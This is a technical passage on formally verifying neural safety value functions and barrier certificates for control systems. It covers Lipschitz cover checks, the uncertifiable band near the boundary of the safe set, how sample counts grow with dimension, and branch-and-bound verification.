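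A reinforcement learning value function can serve as such a certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) considers ordinary discounted sums of rewards, not the safety value. For a task of reaching a set and staying there, the reward can be 1 inside the set and 0 elsewhere. If the policy succeeds with probability 1 and takes at most H steps on average from any state, 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function is a valid certificate. Its expected decrease outside the set is at least (1 − γ)·γ^(H−1) per step.

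This applies to the exact value function, and Abate and colleagues tested it on finite systems where they could compute that function by solving equations. A neural approximation would still need to be checked between samples, and the guaranteed slack is small. For H = 100, the largest guaranteed slack is about 0.0037, at γ = 0.99, for a certificate that can take values up to 100.

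## Why can the states nearest the boundary not be certified?

A Lipschitz check certifies a ball only if the condition holds at its centre with enough slack to cover the rest of the ball. The output V falls to 0 at the edge of the claimed safe set S, and the slack in the invariance condition usually shrinks there too. The states nearest the edge are therefore the hardest to prove safe, and those the check can't certify form the uncertifiable band. A finer cover always narrows the band for the sign of V, but it may not narrow the band for invariance at all.

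### The band left by the sign check

The sign check requires V(x_i) > L_V·ρ, so a sample with a smaller positive output doesn't settle the sign across its ball. If V rises with slope s as one moves inwards from the zero level set, the band is about

L_V·ρ / s

wide. At best, V rises as steeply as its Lipschitz constant allows and the band is ρ wide. If the local slope is a fifth of L_V, the band is 5ρ wide.

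On the first robot grid, L_V is 2.5 and the threshold L_V·ρ is 0.354. At an approach speed of 4 m/s, the true value has a slope of 2.24, so the band is 0.16 wide. At rest, the slope is 1 and the band is 0.35 wide. The band covers about 4 percent of the safe states in the rectangle.

The check misses far more safe states where the value function is flat. Every safe state of the cart in front of the wall has a value of at most 0.3, because the cart must pass through the gap. With the same threshold of 0.354, the check certifies none of these states, although some are more than 7 m from the nearest doomed position. Halving ρ lowers the threshold to 0.177, and the check then certifies the whole flat region.

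Discounting flattens the value in a similar way. In the one-dimensional reach-avoid example of Li and colleagues, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant is 1, but with γ = 0.99 the slope near the boundary at 0.5 is only about 0.24. A cover radius of 0.01 then leaves an uncertified band about 0.04 wide. With γ = 0.95, the value at x = 0 is below the threshold, so the band is more than 0.5 wide in a set of width 2.5.

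A designer who also wants to prove that the output is negative outside S cannot certify a strip of states on that side either. Lindemann and colleagues leave a buffer between their safe and unsafe samples that is always wider than the sum of the two cover radii.

### Exact values have no slack

If the sign check leaves some states undecided, its results for the others still stand. Invariance is less forgiving, because a single failed ball leaves the whole of S unproved. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in S might enter that ball, so the engineer can't simply remove it. The obvious remedy is to retreat to a higher level and certify the smaller set where V ≥ c. Each sample whose ball touches this set must then satisfy

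V(F(x_i)) ≥ c + L_V·L_cl·ρ,

where F is the closed-loop map.

This remedy fails for the exact undiscounted value, which satisfies V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x,u)) }. Wherever the margin l(x) is larger than V(x), the second term is the minimum, so the best next value equals the current one. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, give the continuous-time version, in which V never decreases along optimal trajectories and its best achievable rate of change is exactly 0 where V is below l.

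When the braking robot is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, its value is 1. After 0.1 s of full braking, it is at 4.61 m and 3.8 m/s, and its value is still 4.61 − 3.8²/4 = 1. The value stays at 1 until the robot stops 1 m from the wall. The set where V ≥ 1 therefore has no slack at this state, and the same is true of the sets for c = 0.25 and c = 3 at their own braking states.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses the same kind of grid check for contraction metrics, which prove that neighbouring trajectories converge. The sufficient number of grid points per axis grows in proportion to the Lipschitz constant divided by the slack, so the argument gives no finite number when the slack is zero.

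Discounting can reduce or increase the slack, depending on the formulation. With the standard discount of Fisac and colleagues, the Bellman equation makes the best next value lower than the current one by (1 − γ)(l − V)/γ wherever l is above V. With the discounted reach-avoid value of Li and colleagues, a state outside the target with a positive value can always move to one whose value is at least 1/γ times as high. The table compares the two at a state with value 0.1 and margin 1, using γ = 0.95.

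| Exact function | Best next value | Slack at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted safety value | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard discount | 0.053 | −0.047 |
| Discounted reach-avoid value, outside the target | at least 0.105 | at least 0.005 |

Negative slack means that the set is not invariant, so no cover can prove that it is. For the reach-avoid value, a higher level does help, because the slack at level c is at least c(1 − γ)/γ. But in the one-dimensional example with γ = 0.99, a cover of radius ρ requires a level of about 100ρ, which lies roughly 400ρ inside the true boundary.

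### The true boundary never has slack

Choosing a different function cannot create slack at the boundary of the largest possible safe set. Suppose a state on this boundary is not itself about to fail, so that l is positive there, and some action moves it strictly inside the set. If the dynamics are continuous, the same action also moves states that start slightly outside into the set. Those states would then be safe too, so the original state could not have been on the boundary.

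Choi and colleagues construct a value function that can decrease over time at a limited rate and still reproduces the largest safe set. That limit shrinks to 0 at the boundary, so the function has no slack there either.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* states the underlying condition, Nagumo's theorem. A closed set is control-invariant in continuous time if and only if, at every boundary point, some action moves the state inwards or along the boundary. Motion along the boundary is enough for safety, but it leaves no margin for the Lipschitz check. A certifiable set needs strictly inward motion at every point of its boundary, so it has to be smaller than the largest safe set.

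For linear systems, the loss can be as small as the designer likes. A set C is λ-contractive, for some λ at most 1, if each of its states has an admissible action that leads into the scaled copy λC. Schulze Darup and Cannon (2016), in *On the computation of lambda-contractive sets for linear constrained systems*, note that such sets can approximate the largest control-invariant set arbitrarily closely. They show how to choose λ in advance for a required accuracy, provided the system is controllable and its constraint sets are convex and bounded, with the origin in their interior.

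Guarantees for nonlinear systems are weaker. They concern barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the starting states from the unsafe ones with a boundary that no trajectory can cross. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that a system has such a certificate if it stays safe under small enough perturbations, the starting and unsafe sets are properly separated, and the region outside the unsafe set is bounded. Some systems that are safe only without perturbations have no certificate. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) drops the requirement of a bounded region. Neither theorem guarantees that a network with a given Lipschitz cap can represent the certificate with useful slack.

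For the robot, a designer can create slack by assuming that the brakes are weaker than they are. For an approaching robot, the candidate W = p − v²/3.2 assumes braking at 1.6 m/s², although the robot can brake at 2 m/s². At 4 m/s, one 0.1 s step of full braking then raises W by about 0.1. The candidate excludes about 4 percent of the safe states. Its slack shrinks as the robot slows, to a minimum of 0.002 at about 0.16 m/s, because the robot can hardly change its position within one step.

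Stability proofs have a milder version of the problem, because they exclude only a small region around one point, while a safety proof leaves a strip uncertified along an entire surface. The system doesn't move at the equilibrium, so a Lyapunov function can't decrease there and its slack vanishes at that one point. Wei and colleagues therefore leave out a small ball around the equilibrium, and use the Lipschitz cap to confirm quickly that such a ball lies inside a chosen level set.

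### How the slack vanishes as the set grows

The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1, shows how the number of samples rises near the limit. Its largest safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Take V = c − |x| and the policy π(x) = −x/c, which reaches the control limit exactly at the edge of S. From the edge, the state moves from c to 1.1c − 0.1, so the slack is

c − (1.1c − 0.1) = 0.1(1 − c).

The composed closed-loop constant is 1.1 + 0.1/c. If the proof charges the smallest slack to every sample, the cover radius is 0.1(1 − c)/(1.1 + 0.1/c). Dividing the length of S, 2c, by twice this radius gives

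(11c + 1)/(1 − c)

samples. The last column of the table shows how few are enough when each sample uses its own slack and the engineer places them well.

| c | Safe states lost | Smallest slack | Equally spaced samples | Well-placed samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.02 | 49 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.005 | 229 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.001 | 1,189 | 6 |

With equal spacing, halving the lost share roughly doubles the number of samples. Well-placed samples avoid most of this increase because only the balls at the two ends of S have to be small. At c = 0.99, the radius grows from 0.005 at the ends to almost 0.6 near the middle. With more state variables, the edge is a surface, and small balls have to cover all of it.

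A shorter time step also reduces the slack and so requires more samples. The example is the system x⁺ = (1 + h)x + hu with h = 0.1. If the step is a tenth as long, h is 0.01 and the slack at c = 0.8 falls from 0.02 to 0.002. The number of equally spaced samples rises from 49 to 409, although the physical system is essentially the same. Each step moves the state inwards by only a tenth as much, while neighbouring states are still about as far apart. An engineer can instead prove that the state is back in S after every ten steps, as long as a separate check rules out failures in between.

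### Training slack into the network

In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete create slack through the stricter condition that training enforces at the samples:

V(F(x_i)) ≥ (1 − α)·V(x_i) + δ.

At the edge of S, where V is 0, the next value must be at least δ. The invariance check then works there with any cover radius up to δ/(L_V·L_cl). If the finest cover an engineer can check has radius ρ, δ should therefore be at least L_V·L_cl·ρ.

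If the inequality holds throughout S, δ can be at most α times the maximum of V on S. Each step raises values below δ/α towards δ/α, the fixed point of v → (1 − α)v + δ, and V can't exceed its maximum on S. Values that start at or above δ/α stay at or above it, so the states with V ≥ δ/α form a second invariant set inside S. The one-dimensional example with c = 0.8 is exactly at the limit, with α = 0.025, a maximum of 0.8 and δ = 0.02, and its inner invariant set is the single point x = 0.

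Mulagaleti and Del Prete also prove a version for demands that the engineer has checked only at samples. With the looser rate ᾱ and the matching cover radius from their barrier condition, the states with V ≥ c* form an invariant set, where

c* = (1 − ᾱ)·δ / (α(1 − ᾱ) + ᾱ·L_cl).

An engineer who needs an invariant set but not all of S can stop sampling at level c* and leave the outermost band unchecked.

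They tested this on a system with two state variables, using δ = 0.01, α = 0.2 and ᾱ = 0.4. The level c* was 0.0086, less than 1 percent of the function's maximum of 1.003. With their estimated L_V of about 1.69, the omitted band is at least 0.005 wide, and wider where the function is flatter. The permitted cover radius is 0.0034 at the edge of the certified set and about 0.06 near the function's peak. They suggest estimating the closed-loop constant from sampled slopes, but this does not give a proven upper bound.

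Most of the loss from requiring slack δ doesn't appear in c*, because the requirement also limits how large S can be. In the one-dimensional example, 0.1(1 − c) must be at least δ, so c can be at most 1 − 10δ. Every 0.01 of required slack therefore removes 10 percent of the safe interval. The loss is greater where the controls barely overcome the drift, since retreating from the boundary then gains little slack.

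Training can get stuck if the margin it uses is too small. Preciado describes a learner whose loss is zero once every sample meets a fixed margin. If this margin is smaller than the verifier requires, a candidate can reach zero loss and still fail verification. Adding more samples produces no loss, so the candidate may never change. Preciado calls the range between the two margins the stall band and removes it for the current candidate by tying the training margin to the verifier's requirement.

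This can cause a new problem if the Lipschitz constant is free to grow, because training can then meet a larger margin just by rescaling V, which raises the threshold by the same factor. A hard cap on L_V prevents this. If the designer also caps the policy's Lipschitz constant and knows the constants of the dynamics, they can compute L_V·L_cl·ρ before training and set δ accordingly. Preciado's remedies were to normalise the test function and link the two margins, but neither produced more certificates within the tested budgets in matched experiments on a polynomial system.

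The right response to a failed sample depends on the value of V(F(x_i)). If V(x_i) is at least 0 but V(F(x_i)) is negative, the policy leaves S from that state, so the engineer has to change the policy or the set. If V(F(x_i)) is positive but below the threshold, the result is inconclusive, and a finer cover or a tighter Lipschitz bound may be enough to complete the certification.

### What should a controller do with unproved states?

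The simplest way to handle the uncertified states near the boundary is to treat them as unsafe. A safety filter simulates one step with the task controller's proposed action and accepts the action if the next state lies in the certified set. Otherwise it applies the policy π, which the certificate guarantees will keep the system in the set. If the model is accurate, a robot that starts in the certified set therefore never enters the unproved band.

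At run time, the filter evaluates V at one predicted state rather than over a ball of radius ρ, so the sign-check band excludes no states if the state is known exactly. If the predicted state can be off by up to e, the filter should require V to exceed the certified level by L_V·e. The filter still excludes the states that the invariance proof could not cover. With the candidate W, for example, a robot travelling at 4 m/s has to start braking 5 m from the wall, although its brakes could stop it from 4 m.

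In return, the robot has more freedom at the edge of the set, where W allows any deceleration between 1.6 and 2 m/s² and the exact value allows only full braking. Choi and colleagues warn that switching to the optimal safe control only when V is close to 0 can make the system jerky and sensitive to errors in the computed gradient. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* recommends choosing the action closest to the task controller's that still satisfies the safety condition, which gives smoother corrections. This kind of filter needs a range of acceptable actions, which slack provides.

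Another option is to run a second check when the first one fails. Li and colleagues certify the neighbourhood of the current state online. They simulate the learned policy for T steps without disturbances and record its actions. If the true state starts within ε of the simulated one and receives the same actions, its distance from the simulation after t steps is at most

L_f^t·ε + (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1))·L_fd·D,

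with the same D and L_fd as in the invariance test with disturbances. The program subtracts the largest resulting change from each margin. If the constraint margins stay positive until the target margin is positive, every state in the neighbourhood can reach the target safely. In their drone and highway tasks, this check ran at about 10 Hz, as did a tighter one based on second-order cone programming.

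This check can succeed where V has no slack. The robot at 5 m and 4 m/s lies on the edge of W's set. Under full braking, it stops after 20 steps, 1 m from the wall. With L_f ≈ 1.051, an initial error grows by a factor of at most 2.7 over those steps, so the collision check passes for a ball of radius up to 0.37. The robot must also end in a target where it can stay.

The second check also leaves a band of states near the boundary uncertified. If a disturbance can change the robot's acceleration by 0.1 m/s², the formula allows for a deviation of about 0.33 m after 20 steps. The check then fails for a robot that would stop less than 0.33 m from the wall, even if its starting state is known exactly. If the check fails during operation, the robot can still finish the last action sequence that passed, because the proof for that sequence already covers every disturbance within the bound.

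## How many samples does a certificate need?

The sign check and the invariance check both need a cover, whose size depends above all on the number of state variables, n. To cover a box of side w, cut it into small cubes of side d and put a sample at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are d√n/2 from its centre, so the cover has radius ρ if d = 2ρ/√n. Each side of the box then takes w/d cubes, rounded up, and the whole box takes

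N = ⌈w√n / (2ρ)⌉ⁿ

samples. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* gives the same formula for boxes with unequal sides. The table uses w = 2 and ρ = 0.05, and assumes a computer that checks a billion samples per second.

| State variables | Samples per axis | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 841 | under a microsecond |
| 4 | 40 | 2.56 million | 3 milliseconds |
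| 6 | 49 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 57 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 31 hours |
| 12 | 70 | 1.4 × 10²² | 440,000 years |

A grid is a wasteful cover because its balls overlap. In 12 dimensions, a typical state lies in about a thousand of them. But N balls can't cover more than N times the volume of one ball, so every cover of this box needs at least 1.3 × 10¹⁹ samples, and checking that many would still take 400 years.

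### What each constant costs

The invariance test requires a slack of at least L_V·L_cl·ρ at every sample. If the smallest slack is m, the largest usable radius is m/(L_V·L_cl), and the count becomes

N = ⌈w√n · L_V · L_cl / (2m)⌉ⁿ.

Apart from rounding, the sample count is proportional to the nth power of L_V, L_cl and 1/m. Doubling either Lipschitz constant or halving the slack multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. Even modest overestimates add many samples in higher dimensions. Using the composed closed-loop constant of 1.225 instead of the true 0.975 added only ten samples in the one-dimensional worked example, but it would multiply the count by 2.5 in four dimensions and by about 15 in twelve.

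Choosing each sample based on earlier results can't remove this growth in general. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies algorithms that sample this way to find the maximum of a function with a known Lipschitz bound L and prove the answer correct to within ε. For a constant function, a single evaluation finds the maximum, but the proof takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations, because the function could rise by more than ε at any point farther than ε/L from every sample.

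An invariance proof has the same form, with minus the slack as the function and the smallest slack as ε. If the function's maximum is at most 0, no state in the region violates the condition. The lower bound applies only to methods that use nothing beyond the sampled values and L, so a verifier that also uses the network's weights may need fewer samples.

### Graded sampling

A constant slack is the worst case. In a safety proof, the slack usually grows with distance from the edge of S, as in the one-dimensional examples, so samples deep inside S can be farther apart.

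The main theorem of Bachoc and colleagues, applied to the invariance check, implies that the number of samples is proportional to the integral of 1/s(x)ⁿ over the region, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, where s(x) is the slack at x. The theorem requires the known Lipschitz bound to be strictly greater than the true Lipschitz constant. The constants in the result grow exponentially with n (one contains a factor of 128ⁿ), so the theorem shows how the number of samples depends on the slack but is not useful for estimating that number.

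If the slack is proportional to the distance r from the boundary, a sample at depth r certifies a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of r. To certify every state deeper than s, we can divide the region into layers from s to 2s, 2s to 4s, and so on. Each layer has roughly twice the volume of the one outside it, but each ball has 2ⁿ times the volume, so the layer needs only about 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ as many samples. With two or more state variables, the outermost layer accounts for most of the total. Its volume is proportional to s and the volume of each ball to sⁿ, so it needs order s^(−(n−1)) samples. A uniform cover uses the outermost layer's radius everywhere and needs order s^(−n) samples. With one state variable, every layer needs the same number of samples, and the total grows only as the logarithm of 1/s.

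For a square of side 2, with balls of radius r/2 and s = 0.01, a uniform grid takes about 80,000 samples, and a perfectly graded one would take about 1,500. Halving s quadruples the uniform count and doubles the graded count. In twelve dimensions, grading reduces the count by a factor of about 100, but only from 10³⁴ to 10³².

If the slack is positive at the edge, as it is after training with a margin δ, the proof can cover all of S, and δ replaces s in these estimates. Grading helps little where V is flat, as it is for the cart that must pass through a narrow gap.

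A tight Lipschitz bound can reduce the number of samples much more than grading does. If S is a ball of radius 1 and V(x) = 1 − ‖x‖, one sample at the centre proves that V is non-negative on all of S in any number of dimensions, provided that the proven constant is exactly 1. Bachoc and colleagues give a similar example that takes two evaluations. But if the proven constant is 1.1, the sample at the centre certifies S only out to radius 0.91, and certifying the remaining shell down to depth s again takes order s^(−(n−1)) samples.

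### The two-dimensional experiment

Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested graded sampling on the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ + cos x₁, ẋ₂ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + sin x₁ + u,

with |u| ≤ 2 and time steps of 0.1 s. States less than 0.4 from the origin or more than 2.8 from it are failures, and S has to contain the ring between radii 1.2 and 2. The value network has two layers of ten tanh units. A second network with ten tanh units feeds a small optimisation problem that chooses an action within the limits. They trained both on 20,000 samples with δ = 0.01 and α = 0.01, then used α = 0.2 for verification, which is a weaker demand inside S.

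The proof divides S into bands by the value of V and gives each band the cover radius that its lowest value allows. The baseline treats S as a single band, so the small radius at the edge applies everywhere. Both the proof and the baseline use L_V = 1.6854 and L_cl = 1.4325. In the table, ᾱ is the rate at which the proof lets V fall, and c* is the level at which sampling can stop.

| ᾱ | c* | Samples, one band | Bands | Samples, graded | Reduction | Time, graded |
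|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0086 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 10-fold | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 0.00425 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 16-fold | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 0.00168 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 19-fold | 5.7 s |

A larger ᾱ creates more slack in the interior, so the radius grows faster with depth and grading saves more samples. A recursive formula set the levels between bands. Evenly spaced levels also reduced the sample count, but the formula's levels always needed fewer samples. More bands made verification slower, because the program sampled each band by drawing states from a larger set and discarding those outside the band.

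L_cl is estimated from sampled pairs of states, so these runs are not a strict proof. If the true constant were 10 percent higher, the first row would need about 15 percent more samples.

The reported sample counts are also too high for a grid. At ᾱ = 0.4, the radius at the edge is 0.0034. S lies inside a ring of area 24, which a grid with that radius covers with about 1.03 million samples. The reported counts are closer to what the paper's bound for random samples would give, so the certificates probably hold with less than 100 percent confidence.

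### Why random samples don't help

Drawing states at random is easier than building a grid, but it leaves gaps. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, calculate how large the gaps are. For N uniformly random points in a cube of side 1, the expected cover radius approaches

ρ ≈ ( 2ⁿ⁻¹ · ln N / (n · v_n · N) )^(1/n),

where v_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The number of points therefore grows as ρ^(−n)·log(1/ρ). For the box of side 2 and a radius of 0.05, the formula gives about 4,300 points in two dimensions, 17 million in four, 1.1 × 10¹¹ in six and 1.1 × 10²³ in twelve. These are five to eight times the grid counts.

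The exponential growth comes from the volume of the balls. In twelve dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 fills about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ of the box, which is also the chance that a random sample lands in it. The logarithm appears because a cover has to reach every part of the box, and the last few gaps take many samples to fill.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete avoid the logarithm by not asking for a cover. The set of states that violate the condition is fixed before the sampling starts, so the samples need to hit only that set. If N random samples from a band all pass, then with confidence 1 − θ the violating states make up at most

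7 ln(2/θ) / (3(N − 1))

of the band's volume. Once N is large enough, this is too little to contain a ball of radius ρ. But the required N still grows as ρ^(−n), and they acknowledge that it is exponential in the dimension.

They also overlook the edges of the band. They assume that if the violating set contains no ball of radius ρ, every violating state has a passing state within about ρ. Suppose the band is the interval from 0 to 1 and the states from 0 to 0.4 violate the condition. The largest ball inside the violating set has radius 0.2, but the state at 0 is 0.4 away from the nearest passing state. The problem is worse at a corner in higher dimensions, because only 1/2ⁿ of an n-dimensional ball centred there lies inside the box.

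Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, include that factor of 1/2ⁿ. They consider three connected rooms whose temperatures follow an unknown random process, and show with 99 percent confidence that the probability of no room overheating within 15 minutes is at least 80 percent. This took 6 million random states with 400 simulated next states for each, or 2.4 billion transitions. The conditions held at the samples with a slack of 0.46, of which the Lipschitz argument required 0.39, using a Lipschitz constant they estimated from data.

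With twelve rooms, the same number of samples would be almost useless. Even if the other terms in the bound stayed the same, the radius would rise from 0.26 to 9.1 °C, in a temperature range only 13 °C wide, and the Lipschitz argument would need a slack of almost 14. Some probabilistic guarantees need a number of samples that doesn't depend on n, but they limit how often failures occur rather than ruling them out.

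### Local constants

Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each ball reduces the base of the sample count but not the exponent n. If the constant is half as large in some part of the region, that part needs 1/2ⁿ as many samples. The saving is large where the function changes slowly, but the steepest part can still account for most of the total.

Hsieh and colleagues use regional constants in their stability proofs. Their program divides the region into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, with samples at the corners. A solver then either proves the stability condition on a triangle or returns a state where the bound is inconclusive, which becomes a new sample. Fewer than 500 samples were enough for the oscillator that had previously taken 9 million, and the triangles' diameters ranged from 0.02 to 0.58.

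That was their best case. Another system with two state variables took 96 samples when the region had radius 1 and 116,843 at radius 5. At radius 10 it exceeded the limit of 500,000. One system with three state variables exceeded the limit even at radius 1. The program also failed on an inverted pendulum whose neural controller reacts very abruptly, which pushes the Lipschitz bounds to around 10,000. The program stopped there after 78,182 samples without a proof, although a verifier that used the system's equations confirmed that the Lyapunov function was valid.

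### Splitting the system

Decomposition reduces the exponent. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* splits a quadcopter model with ten state variables into two subsystems with four variables each and one with two. A solver with N grid points per axis then needs 2N⁴ + N² points instead of N¹⁰. The same split would reduce the number of samples a certificate needs by more than grading does. With w = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the cover would shrink from about 10¹⁸ samples to 5.1 million.

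The result is exact only if the parts are completely decoupled or form self-contained subsystems, meaning groups of variables, possibly overlapping, whose motion doesn't depend on any state variable outside the group. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) shows how to reconstruct the full set of doomed states from the lower-dimensional sets in such cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, reports results for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

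If each subsystem has to respect only its own limits, a designer can train a separate value network for each and use the minimum of their outputs. The policies must also be separate, because a single policy network that takes the entire state as input makes each subsystem's next state depend on all the variables. Shared controls cause a similar problem, since an action that keeps one subsystem safe may endanger another.

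When the split isn't exact, the overview suggests treating the missing variables as disturbances. This is safe, but it uses up slack that a finer cover can't recover, so splitting strongly coupled parts may leave no slack.

### Low-dimensional structure

Some systems have many state variables but few that matter for safety. If V and the closed-loop map barely change with a variable, the designer can scale it so that its whole range is shorter than the grid spacing. One sample along that axis is then enough. If eight of twelve state variables were this unimportant, the cover in the table would shrink from 1.4 × 10²² samples to 70⁴, or 24 million.

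Alternatively, the system may stay near a low-dimensional surface, as a robot repeating one motion may do. Reznikov and Saff prove that when random points lie on a smooth s-dimensional surface, the exponent is s, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Samples on the surface can also cover states near it. If the surface is flat, samples that cover it with radius 0.04 also cover states up to 0.03 away from it with radius 0.05. For a three-dimensional patch of side 2, that takes 85,184 samples.

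If states can be more than ρ from the surface, samples on the surface no longer cover them, and the number of samples needed depends on the other dimensions again. The thin region around the surface must also be invariant, so its certificate has to prove that the policy drives the state back towards the surface, including after a disturbance. Hsieh and colleagues similarly suggest that checking only reachable states could save samples, but a proof would first have to establish which states are reachable.

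### The size of current safety critics

Without such structure, a cover is practical for perhaps six to eight state variables. Grid solvers that compute V directly already handle five or six, so a Lipschitz certificate can handle only slightly more. Its practical advantages are that the checks are independent of each other, each runs once, and the computer doesn't have to store the samples.

Researchers now train safety critics for much larger systems. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one critic for several two-armed robots with six or seven joints per arm. Counting an angle and a velocity for each joint gives 24 or 28 state variables, before adding any for the surroundings. With w = 2 and ρ = 0.05, a grid in 24 dimensions has 6 × 10⁴⁷ samples. Certifying each arm separately would still leave at least 12 variables per arm, and the last row of the first table covers the 12-variable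 case.

The critic receives 256 numbers for each moving link rather than these variables directly. For a robot with six joints per arm and two grippers, that makes 3,584 numbers. The critic also receives features of the scene and uses attention layers, which have no general upper limit on their slope. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1 to 39.8 percent on the robots used for training, but Tabbara and colleagues state that it provides no formal guarantee.

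The humanoid in *FAITH* has 29 degrees of freedom and therefore at least 58 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) presents learned value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, and for a small racing car whose observations contain more than 16,000 numbers. A certificate could in principle cover the car's state variables instead, which are far fewer. But it would then need a Lipschitz constant for the map from state to observation, which may not exist because sensor readings can jump when an obstacle comes into view.

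A coarser grid can't close gaps of this size. Suppose V is negative outside a box of side 2. Then V can't exceed L_V anywhere in the box, because every state in it is within a distance of 1 from the edge. A sample can pass the sign check only if ρ is below 1, which requires more than √n samples per axis. For 24 state variables, the coarsest grid on which any sample could pass therefore has 5²⁴ (about 6 × 10¹⁶) samples, and for 80 it has 9⁸⁰ (about 2 × 10⁷⁶).

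## Which other deterministic checks need fewer samples?

The lower limit on the number of samples applies only to proofs based solely on sampled values and a Lipschitz constant. An engineer usually also knows the network's weights and often has a formula for the dynamics, so a program can also use derivatives or check whole regions at once.

### Splitting only the boxes that fail

Branch and bound starts with one box around the whole region. It computes a lower bound, valid throughout the box, on the quantity that must be nonnegative. For invariance, that quantity is V(F(x)), where F is the closed-loop map. If the bound is at least 0, the box needs no more work. Otherwise the program halves the box along its longest side and tests both halves. Small boxes appear only where the slack is small, as in graded sampling, but nobody has to plan them.

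Under the policy u = −1.25x, the system x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u has next state 0.975x. With the smooth function V = 0.64 − x², the claimed safe set is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8. On this interval, V(F(x)) = 0.64 − 0.951x², which has a slope of at most 1.521 and falls to 0.0316 at the ends. An evenly spaced cover needs 39 samples. Branch and bound with the same Lipschitz constant tests 11 intervals: the whole interval, its two halves, its four quarters, and the two halves of each outer quarter.

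Derivatives reduce the count further. Wei and colleagues compute the gradient of the tested function Φ at the centre m of the box and use the bound

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − Σ_i |∂Φ/∂x_i(m)|·v_i − ½H·‖v‖²,

where v_i is half the length of the box along axis i and H is an upper limit on the size of the second derivative. In the example, the gradient at 0 is zero and H is 1.901, so the bound for the whole interval is 0.64 − ½ × 1.901 × 0.64 = 0.0316. One evaluation proves invariance. The bound is exact here because the function is quadratic.

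In general, the gradient bound is within H·‖v‖² of the true minimum over the box, while the Lipschitz bound's error shrinks only in proportion to ‖v‖. Where the slack is 0.0001, a Lipschitz proof therefore needs boxes about 0.0001 wide, but the gradient bound works with boxes about 0.01 wide. Wei and colleagues also have a version that computes second derivatives at the centre of the box. Its error still shrinks with the square of the box size, but depends on those local values instead of the worst-case H, plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube. Their program computes every available bound and keeps the best one.

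A Lipschitz cap makes H easy to compute. A network's second derivative comes from the curvature of its activations, and in a capped network the other layers can't amplify that curvature by more than the cap. The contributions of the layers therefore add up instead of multiplying. For orthogonal or spectrally normalised layers,

H ≤ K^(3/2) · s · (number of hidden layers),

where K is the cap, split evenly between input and output, and s is the largest second derivative of the activation, about 0.77 for tanh. The limit on the third derivative grows with the square of the depth. These bounds rule out ReLU and MaxMin, whose slopes jump.

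Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes. For a function with K = 1 and H = 0.77 on a four-dimensional unit cube, and an accuracy of 0.001, the limits are on the order of 1.6 × 10¹³ with the Lipschitz bound and 9.5 million with the gradient bound. In eight dimensions they are 4 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Using derivatives halves the exponent, but the limit still grows exponentially with dimension.

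The measured times follow the same pattern. The table lists times for verifying Lyapunov functions with one hidden layer on a graphics card. It compares the Lipschitz bound alone with all the bounds combined, because Wei and colleagues did not time the gradient and second-derivative versions separately.

| System | State variables | Function is positive: Lipschitz only | All bounds | Function decreases: Lipschitz only | All bounds |
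|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.16 s | 0.31 s | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 h | 0.35 s | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 0.79 s | – | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9 s | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

On the pendulum, the Lipschitz bound performs best because each box takes less work, but it finished neither check on systems with four or more state variables. dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities, exceeded the time limit on both checks for the three larger systems.

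Proving the decrease takes far longer than proving that the function is positive, probably in large part because of the policy. The policy is a ReLU network without a second derivative, so the proof can bound the change in its action only by its Lipschitz constant times the size of the box. For the cartpole, that constant is 84. An invariance check for a safety value function would have the same difficulty, because V(f(x, π(x))) also contains the policy. A smooth policy, or a lower cap on the policy's Lipschitz constant, might save more time than a better value network.

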